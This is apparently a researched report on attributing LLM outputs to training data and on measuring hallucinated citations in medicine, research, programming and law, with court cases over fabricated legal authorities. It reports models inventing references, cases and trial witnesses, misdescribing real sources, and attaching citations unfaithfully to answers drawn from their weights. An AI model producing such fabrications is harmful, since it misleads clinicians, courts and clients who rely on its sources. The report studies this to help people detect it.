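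Chang and colleagues tested models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The passages TrackStar identified were more likely to state the fact in the larger models, and as each model was trained on more text. Today's leading models are much larger, so the two kinds of source may overlap more in them, but the gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters.

The measure of influence also has a weakness, because it identifies passages that would change the finished model, which are not necessarily the ones the model learned the fact from. If the model learned a common fact early in training, another passage stating it would change the model little. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason supporting passages were less common among the top results for the most frequent facts.

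TrackStar also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5 percent of these, it found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was acceptable. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset listed only "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information. A developer investigating a wrong dose could use such a trace to tell whether the model guessed or copied the error from a bad document.

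### Word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens

If a developer gives up on measuring influence, tracing becomes much faster. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that looks for exact matches between an answer and the training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. For the largest of the models it supported at launch, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

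1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To choose them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage. A low product usually means that the passage is long and contains unusual words.
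3. It fetches up to ten extracts from training documents that contain each passage. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It uses BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the question and the whole answer, and highlights the matches in the answer.

Reading all the training data for the first step would take far too long, so the developers sort the data in advance. The result is the same as if they had copied out the training text from its first token to the end, then from its second token to the end, and so on, and put all the copies in alphabetical order. The tool stores only the order, in a structure called a *suffix array*.

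Suppose an answer includes the words "give half the usual dose on dialysis days". The tool finds where these words would fall in the sorted list. The entry that shares the longest opening with them is next to that place. If that entry begins "give half the usual dose to patients", the longest match starting at "give" is "give half the usual dose". Each step of a lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion entries take only about 42 steps. The tool runs the lookups from every position in the answer at the same time. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took 4.46 seconds on average.

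A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. "Half the usual dose" could match pages about dozens of other drugs, while the page the model learned this dose from might have said "reduce by 50 percent" and not match. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. But they suggest using the tool for fact-checking, since a user can often open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable. The pharmacist could use it to look for a supporting source, much like a search engine limited to the training data.

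### Finding the right article among 3,537 inventions

Tests on real training data can't be checked with certainty, because nobody knows which document a model learned a fact from. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues in 2026 had language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about things that do not exist. They continued pretraining nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and variants of them. They then asked the models five short questions about each article and tested whether various methods could find the article each answer came from.

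The variants included paraphrases, which counted as correct, and the on-topic but unhelpful anti-documents, which did not. The researchers also disguised the questions, for instance by adding irrelevant text or asking them indirectly. They trained a ranking program to prefer real sources to anti-documents, using 80 percent of the articles, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers for which the right article ranked in the top ten, averaged across the nine models.

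| Form of the question | Best of 11 text-search methods | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Within a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The ranker is a clear improvement, but it found the right article for fewer than one in five indirect questions. It also searched only a few thousand articles and their variants, and accuracy can fall sharply when there is more text to search. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK, an earlier influence method, scored 0.401 out of 1 on a fact-tracing task with 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

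The test also relies on the assumption that the article the question was based on is the source of the answer. The ranker can use the question as well as the answer, so it may partly be matching documents to the question's topic. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high-ranking document as evidence of support, not as proof that the document caused the answer.

### Training on the answer instead

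Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measure how training the model on an answer affects its predictions of each document, whereas the usual approach is to estimate how each document affects the answer. They assume that influence works similarly in both directions.

One method starts with two copies of the finished model. Ten training steps make one copy more likely to produce the answer, and ten steps in the opposite direction make the other less likely to produce it. A training document's score is the difference between the two copies' prediction errors on that document. If the answer is about a drug, a document about that drug should become easier for one copy to predict and harder for the other, while the errors on an unrelated document should hardly change.

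The researchers tested this on two small GPT-2-style models that they trained, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and the other on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. For each generated text, they trained the original model for one step on the top 20 extracts a method found, then measured how much the text's probability changed in either direction.

| Method | Average change, Wikipedia | Average change, literature |
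|---|---|---|
| Random extracts | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| TrackStar | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| Gecko | 14.5% | 258.5% |
| Bidirectional method | 76.7% | 470.7% |

The new method did best on both, although BM25 was ahead on Wikipedia when each method chose only one extract. Because the models were small, the researchers could also try the ideal test. For four generated texts, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 extracts from the literary training set and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the extracts chosen by the bidirectional method made the texts harder to predict than removing those chosen by the other methods. This is the most direct evidence for any of these methods, but it covers only four texts and a very small model.

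In Berdoz and colleagues' test on Wikipedia, TrackStar barely beat random choice and plain text search easily beat TrackStar, whereas Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar beat text search when they tested for influence. Berdoz and colleagues used whole generated sentences instead of one-line facts, counted changes in both directions, and left out one of TrackStar's corrections. Because the results depend so much on the test, a ranked list of influential documents is not a reliable bibliography.

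### Answers that resemble no training document

Some answers may have no source document to find. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (*Un-Attributability*, 2025) looked for outputs that do not closely resemble anything in the training data. They split the public training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models, into chunks of up to 512 tokens. For each output, they retrieved the 100 chunks closest in meaning, then compared these with the output in more detail.

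A similarity score means little alone, so they also scored human-written text that was not in the training data. They call an output *un-attributable* if it resembles its nearest training chunk less than the human text resembles its own. When the models continued a human-written passage, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human continuation, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most of the models' correct answers were further from the training data than the reference answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made SmolLM2's answers more novel.

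An answer can be novel because the model combined facts correctly or because it made something up. Davydov and colleagues tried to exclude made-up answers by including only correct ones, but one of their examples shows how hard this is. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 output a warning that it could block the digestive system. The researchers count this as both correct and novel, although the gum passes through according to the reference answer.

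The method also compares an output with only one chunk at a time. If the model derived the pharmacist's dose from one page about the drug and another about the kidneys, the answer might be un-attributable even though both pages contributed. A later version of the paper cautions against using the scores to claim where a text came from.

When influence is this diffuse, researchers can trace it to types of document instead. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) divides an open training set into 576 groups by topic and format and uses TrackStar to estimate how much each group helps or hinders a model's social reasoning. A similar analysis could show a developer that medical question-and-answer pages contribute to bad dosing advice, but it would not give the pharmacist a document to check.

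### Cost and closed training data

Tracing influence still requires a lot of storage or computation. The TrackStar index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes, and an equally detailed index of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes. The bidirectional method doesn't store an index, but for every answer it traces, it has to run both altered copies of the model over all the training data, which for C4 means processing 320 billion tokens. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest existing ones.

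These costs are easier to justify for a developer than for someone checking a single answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how well it guides decisions about training data, and that its distinctive value is explaining why some data help.

For everyone else, closed training data are a bigger obstacle than the computation required. The pharmacist could not use any of these methods to trace an answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, however much computing power the hospital had.

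The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used, describe the data they collected from the web, and disclose whether they trained on users' data or on the output of other models. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much text each supplied. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000 domains.

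The summary does not have to identify individual documents or give the exact mix of sources. Developers only have to place the total amount of data in one of three very broad ranges, and they can describe many private datasets in general terms. A reader might therefore learn that a developer scraped a large medical website, but not which pages it used or whether they included the current dosing table. The ranking by size is also unhelpful for specialised work, because a small hospital website with the only good page on a rare drug could easily fall outside the top 10 percent.

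Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content and found only five as of January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. Developers had been required to publish them since August 2025, but enforcement was not due to start until August 2026, and models already on the market before the requirement began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

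The Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list. Disclosure is voluntary, and a medical publisher would learn only whether its website was in the training data, not whether the model's advice on a particular drug came from that website.

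## The citations that models supply

The pharmacist cannot trace the model's answer to its training data, but can look up the article the model cites without knowing how the model works. Looking it up confirms that the recommended dose has a published source only if the article exists, the citation is accurate enough to find it, and the article gives that dose.

### Four ways a citation can fail

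Suppose the model recommends half the usual dose and names a journal article. Four things can be wrong with the citation.

| Fault | The pharmacist's case | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | No journal ever published the article | Search for the title |
| The details are wrong | The article exists, but the year, journal or authors differ | Compare the citation with a library record |
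| The document does not support the claim | The trial is real, but it excluded patients with kidney failure | Read the article |
| The document played no part in the answer | The article does recommend half the dose, but the model took the figure from its weights | The text gives no sign of it |

An invented article and wrong details are both *reference failures*, while a real article that does not say what the model claims is a *content failure*. A model may also cite an article it never used. For this case, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Wallat, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the claim, and *faithful* if the model used the document to produce the claim.

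A pharmacist can resolve a wrong year in a few minutes and will notice an invented article when the search for it fails. Content failures are more dangerous because the citation looks right until someone reads the article. An unfaithful citation does no immediate harm if the article supports the dose. But a model that adds citations to answers it already had may add them just as readily to wrong answers, and van Dort and Heuss point to evidence that even misleading explanations increase people's trust in AI output.

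### How retrieval produces a cited answer

A model that answers from parametric knowledge writes a reference in the same way as any other text, so it can get every part of it wrong. Retrieval removes some of these errors and creates openings for others. A typical system works like this:

1. The software turns the question into one or more searches. If the search leaves out kidney failure, it will find pages about the right drug that are no help with the dose.
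2. A search engine returns links with short extracts, and the software opens some of them. Fan and colleagues note that the models they tested could not open PDF files directly from the links they retrieved, although many research papers are available mainly in that form. A model may therefore cite a paper after seeing only its abstract.
3. The software divides the pages into passages, ranks them by relevance, and puts the best ones in the prompt with a number for each. The dosing table may rank too low to be included, or may lose its row headings on the way.
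4. The model writes its answer and places the number of a passage after each claim. It may misread the passage, go further than the passage does, or answer from its weights and add a number because the passage looks relevant.
5. The software replaces each number with the link and title it saved earlier. References produced this way nearly always exist. If the model writes out the reference itself, it can still get the year wrong or name an article that the search never found.

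Some systems write the answer first and then look for documents that match each sentence. A document found afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, so every such citation is unfaithful, though it may well be correct. Searching for support also risks bias, because it tends to find an old guideline that agrees with the answer and miss the revised one that doesn't.

Retrieval works very well on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and about 3 percent of the test's reference answers may be wrong. But each of those questions can be answered with one fact, while a professional's question usually needs an answer with a dozen claims, each of which should have its own source.

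### A test that reads the cited documents

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard (February 2026), for answers of this kind. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, and the medical ones from published guidelines. One medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, including their mechanism and typical targets.

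Every prompt includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. To save money, the researchers scored only 100 conversations in each of the first three domains, and all 200 on programming. They drew up to five claims from each answer outside programming, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each of those domains.

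An automatic judge then checks each claim by searching the web in up to five rounds, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words. It decides separately whether the reference is accurate and whether the document supports the claim, and counts the claim as hallucinated if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it stresses that the answers should not change over time.

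For legal claims, the judge is instructed to fail any citation with a wrong year or page number and any description that the source supports only in part. It does not penalise a model for saying that it would need to check a source. It also does not penalise a false claim made without a source, because it extracts only claims with references.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that do not exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the data library pandas. One invented package or function makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The programming rates are therefore percentages of answers, while the other rates are percentages of claims, and the published average combines the two.

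| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
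| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

All these models came out in 2025, and current ones probably have lower rates. Within each developer's range, larger and newer models generally did better. Most models did worse on less common programming languages. GPT-5 invented something in 62.0 percent of its answers about Elixir and 28.7 percent of those about Python, although the rates for Opus 4.5 were closer, at 23.3 and 20.0 percent.

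Web search halved the average for Opus 4.5, but it did not help in every field. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are better read as no improvement than as harm.

The reliability of these rates depends on the judge. The two postgraduate students who checked claims by hand agreed with each other on 93.5 percent of references and 92.5 percent of content. The judge matched the labels they settled on for 97.0 percent of references but only 87.9 percent of content. An older checker called SAFE, which reads search-engine extracts instead of full documents, matched 81.8 percent on content. Because the judge differed from the students' labels on about one content verdict in eight, the benchmark can show that search made a large difference to Opus 4.5, but it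 cannot reliably rank models that are a few points apart. The researchers made this comparison only for research questions, so the judge's accuracy in law or medicine is less certain.

### What web search repairs

Fan and colleagues published separate rates of reference failure and content failure for the research questions. The last column shows the claims whose reference was accurate but did not support them, calculated by subtracting the reference failures from the total.

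| Share of claims (%) | Reference failure | Content failure | Either | Accurate reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |

Search eliminated most of the reference failures for both models. Among claims with an accurate reference, the share that the reference did not support fell by half for Opus 4.5, to about a quarter, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, staying at about half. Someone who checked only whether GPT-5.2-thinking's references existed would have seen a large improvement and missed these unsupported claims.

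Claude cited many more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers, which it might not have been able to open. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly by choosing sources that were easier to read. Encyclopaedia pages are a sensible choice for a general question, but they are weaker evidence for a dose than the manufacturer's table, and HalluHard does not give a higher score for a better source.

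The researchers also suggest why models get a paper's contents wrong more often than its reference, even without search. A paper's title appears in reference lists and catalogues on many web pages, but its detailed findings may appear only in the paper, so a model can learn the title better than the findings.

More reasoning gave mixed results. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4 percent without reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent at the medium setting and 25.7 percent at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every setting. Both models wrote more as they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to make errors. The number of different references in GPT-5.2's answers rose from 647 to 920.

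### Errors over three turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. A model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, so any false reference it has already written is part of the text it continues from, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions came up again. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20 percent), but Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256 (4 percent).

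Copying is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A false claim can also lead to new errors without its reference appearing again, for instance if the user asks for more detail about it. The follow-up questions may also be harder. The researchers instruct the simulated legal user to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, which would tend to move the conversation towards rarer facts. Giving a model the same follow-up questions after a corrected version of its first answer would separate these causes, but HalluHard does not include that comparison.

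In programming, by contrast, hallucination rates fell in later turns. The conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to invent details. A pharmacist who finds a false reference would do better to start a new conversation than to ask the model to continue.

### How the citation format changes the errors

The citation format a user requests also matters. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for citations in seven formats. Five were reference styles, of which NLM, AMA and Vancouver are common in medicine and APA and MLA are more common in other fields. The other two were bare identifiers, the DOI (a string of characters that identifies a publication) and the PMID (an article's number in PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature).

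The researchers tried to match each citation to an article in PubMed and treated it as fabricated if they couldn't. When they found a match, they used a small language model, Med-V1, to assess whether the article's title and abstract at least partly supported the claim.

| Format | Citations matched to an article | Unsupported among matched, GPT-4o | Unsupported among matched, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
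| NLM, AMA, Vancouver | 61.4–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% (all five styles) | 44.9–53.0% (all five styles) |
| APA, MLA | 44.6–50.4% | as above | as above |
| DOI | a minority | above 80% | 47.5% |
| PMID | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

When a model guesses a PMID, the number nearly always leads to a real article, because PubMed numbers its articles in sequence and almost any plausible number belongs to one of them. The article is nearly always about something else, so checking only that it exists won't reveal the error. GPT-5, for example, supported a claim about skin moisturisers with the PMID of a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery. Guessed DOIs usually lead nowhere, so the reader notices the problem. A pharmacist might well ask a model for PMIDs to make its references quicker to check, but if the model guesses them, nearly all the links will open irrelevant articles. A system that copies the PMID from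 a record it has retrieved avoids this problem.

Fewer than half of the citations in any ordinary style led to an article that supported the claim, even if one combines the best matching rate with the lowest rate of unsupported claims. Long answers worsened the problem. In Vancouver style, GPT-5 averaged 36.3 claims per answer, of which 8.3 had a supporting article. Human experts who answered the same questions averaged 10.3 claims.

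Both steps of the method probably overstate the models' errors. In the first step, a citation to a real article could fail to match because of a wrong page number, and a citation to a real guideline or book could fail because PubMed doesn't list it. Some of the difference between reference styles may come from the matching tool. The second step misses any support that appears only in the full text.

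Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 single-citation statements from 6,152 clinical practice guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. Med-V1 found full or partial support in the cited abstract for 54.2 percent of them. The rule the researchers used for chatbots would count the other 45.8 percent as hallucinated content, a rate within GPT-5's range for ordinary styles. The comparison is rough because statements in guidelines differ from those in chatbot answers, but it suggests that much of the measured content failure in ordinary styles comes from reading only abstracts. Reading only abstracts cannot explain the far higher rates for PMIDs, or the many citations that matched nothing.

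### What automatic checkers catch and miss

Tools like Med-V1 and HalluHard's judge split an answer into separate claims, find the document cited for each, and have a language model decide whether the document supports the claim. They catch invented references most reliably, because a catalogue search can usually show whether an article exists, while it is harder to judge whether the article supports the claim.

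Med-V1 has only three billion parameters, so it can check thousands of citations at low cost. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs of claims and articles, using larger models to generate both the claims and the verdicts. It scores each pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). On five sets of biomedical claims, its two versions gave the expected verdict about 73 percent of the time, while much larger models, including GPT-5, did so between 72 and 74 percent of the time.

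Many of Med-V1's apparent errors were not real ones, which matters because a checker that was wrong on a quarter of claims would be almost useless. Two people reviewed 200 verdicts that differed from the expected answer. They found Med-V1's verdict acceptable in 127 cases and the claim itself badly written in another 12. People also disagree about what counts as support. When three annotators with biomedical training each scored 100 pairs on the five-point scale, their scores matched their later consensus in only 54, 57 and 69 cases. Even when the scale was reduced to support, contradiction or neither, no annotator matched the consensus in more than 78 cases.

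Med-V1 flagged about 2,700 of the 57,000 guideline statements as contradicting the sources they cited. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. The rest included errors by Med-V1, poorly extracted claims and cases in which the abstract did not contain enough information. Of the 32 confirmed errors, 17 concerned how well a treatment works. According to one guideline, exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the small trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

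Reading three flagged statements to find one real error is a good use of a reviewer's time compared with reading all 57,000. However, a hospital could not let such a tool reject citations on its own, because two of every three flags are false alarms. The audit also does not show how many errors Med-V1 missed, because the reviewers did not examine the statements it had passed. It does show that experts also cite articles that contradict their claims, so citations in guidelines deserve an occasional check as well.

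Developers are still changing how these checkers work. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara, an AI company, has ranked models since 2023 with a detector built to find unsupported statements. Because current detection methods have limitations, the company has added a language-model judge that uses a collection of human-labelled hallucinations. Vectara uses "faithfulness" to mean that an answer agrees with the documents supplied, which is closer to what van Dort and Heuss call correctness.

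A claim-by-claim checker does not look for some kinds of error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Med-V1 does not assess the quality of the evidence, the design of the study or whether its results apply to other patients. If the pharmacist's model recommended a dose from a withdrawn edition of a guideline and cited that edition accurately, the checker would confirm that the document supports the claim. Finding the mistake would require a search for newer guidelines.

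### Citations added to an answer the model already had

Comparing a claim with a document shows whether the document could support the claim, but not whether the model used it. A tester can check this by changing the document. Suppose a retrieved page recommends half the usual dose, and the tester changes this to a quarter. If the model still recommends half and cites the page, the figure came from somewhere else. Removing the page is a weaker test, because another page in the prompt may give the same dose.

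Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside the model Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it short factual questions, each with one document, and told it to cite the document only if it contained relevant information. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something unrelated. After writing the answer, the model either opened a square bracket to begin a citation or ended the sentence with a full stop.

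The researchers then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If the copied part matters to the decision, the preference for a bracket over a full stop should change. They measured the change as

score = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. "Clean" is the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the run with the unrelated one, and "patched" is the corrupted run after the copying. If the preference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and a patch raises it from −2 to −1, the score is 1/5, so the patch restored a fifth of the difference.

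The model's citations seemed to depend largely on matching names. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation, although the question was identical in both. That activity apparently recorded whether the same name had occurred in the document. Many other parts of the model then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60 percent of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single one typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent.

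Van Dort and Heuss found that the activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation, although one would expect it to be decisive if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and left the accuracy of the answers almost unchanged. Weakening a similar set removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. Citing and answering thus appear to be partly separate processes in this model.

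However, this test was unusually easy to pass by matching names. The relevant document contained the name in the question and the unrelated one did not, so a model that matched names would nearly always cite correctly. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital, like the anti-documents that Li and colleagues wrote for their tracing experiments. Van Dort and Heuss also did not work out how the model produced its answers, so they cannot identify any particular citation as unfaithful.

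On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, their model cited exactly the right ones only 0.1 percent of the time. Strengthening the same components raised this to 2.4 percent. The model is small and dates from 2024, and larger models trained to cite may use better methods.

If models rely on names when choosing citations, a pharmacist asking about a dose in kidney failure is more likely to get a citation that doesn't support the answer than someone asking about capital cities. Many pages mention a drug, but few include how to adjust its dose in kidney failure. A model could take the adjusted dose from its weights and cite a page that only mentions the drug. The pharmacist would open the page and find that the dose isn't there.

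## Law and software, where a reference can be looked up

Lawyers cite court decisions to support their arguments, and programmers reuse code by naming it. Both kinds of reference take seconds to look up, so these fields show how much a quick check can catch.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, as the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief. Steven Schwartz, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for cases because his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal decisions. At least six of the decisions cited in the filing did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions,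 which ChatGPT had also written.

In June 2023 Judge Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that they also had to notify every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also noted in *Mata v. Avianca* that the lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm had accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

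Invented cases were only part of the problem with the ChatGPT of early 2023, which is long obsolete. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Avianca's lawyers found a few of the cited cases, but that these did not support the claims.

### Counting the court cases

Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database had listed 1,455 in mid-May.

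Charlotin's count covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a false citation but sometimes an exhibit or an argument. An accusation by the other side is not enough, but the count includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. It leaves out false citations that no court noticed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a looser rule for the United Kingdom, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Its total reached 100 in October.

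New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, but part of it may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Vaquill AI reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, so Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks, more than Robert's 117 for the quarter so far. Some of the additions were presumably older decisions, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise.

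Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. That may be right, but nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the total number of cases or the trend.

The entries are more informative about which errors courts notice. In a copy of the database from late January 2026, the 50 most recent decisions cover about two weeks. Charlotin classified 47 of them as involving invented cases or other invented material, 17 as involving misrepresented material and 10 as involving false quotations. Many involved more than one of these, but none was listed for misrepresentation alone.

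When an AI tool misdescribes a real case but invents none, courts may miss the error or blame it on bad lawyering. It is less likely that such errors are rare, since Fan and colleagues found that models misreport real documents much more often than they invent references.

In 28 of the 50 cases, the person who relied on AI had no lawyer. Many people without a lawyer have neither a subscription to a legal database nor the training to interpret what it contains.

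### A lawsuit in which both sides cited nonexistent cases

In June 2026 a judge removed every lawyer from a Mississippi lawsuit in which a Louisiana lawyer was suing the city of Aberdeen over unpaid legal fees. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the city's filings cited four cases that do not exist, and the plaintiff's cited two.

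On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used an AI tool and filed the results without checking them, and a local lawyer had allowed their signature to go on the filing without reading the cases. The city's lead lawyer said the makers of her research software had built it for the places where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output. The plaintiff's lead lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases. Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her, and noted that the lawyer had filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case two months after apologising in court.

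Aycock relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The standard is objective, so an honest belief that the cited cases were real is no defence. Aycock quoted an earlier decision's statement that the duty "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel." The rule applies equally to people without lawyers.

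The city's lead lawyer also argued that her statements of law were correct even though her citations were not. Aycock gave her no credit for this, and quoted another court, which had called such a coincidence a "stroke of pure luck". A court therefore needs not only a correct statement of the law but also the decision that makes it correct, which it cannot read if the case does not exist.

The fines totalled $8,000, and the two out-of-state lawyers cannot appear in that court for two years. Aycock had already cancelled the clients' March trial, and both sides now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

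### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

ChatGPT invented evidence in a New Mexico case, where defence lawyer Stephen Aarons was appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. His brief to the state's Supreme Court then included police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The invented details apparently included a statement that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

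In September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. He told Reuters that he had made an honest mistake and hadn't understood how much AI could hallucinate. The federal appeals court that covers Mississippi had already ruled, in a decision that Aycock quoted, that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

A search of published decisions could not have exposed these errors, because trial witnesses do not appear in an index of case law. Aarons already had the document to check, which was the transcript. A language model's summary has to be compared with the original document, even though people often consider summarising a safer use of a model than asking it for facts. The client now has a public defender, and the appeal was still pending when Reuters reported the fine.

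### A fake case, a false quotation and a misdescribed case

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, gave the clearest judicial account of the different errors. Three judges disciplined two immigration lawyers for briefs that contained all of these errors. The firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write its briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The lawyers eventually conceded that the graduates had probably used AI.

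| Error | Example from the briefs | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Eduardo v. Garland", with a volume and page number | Look up the case |
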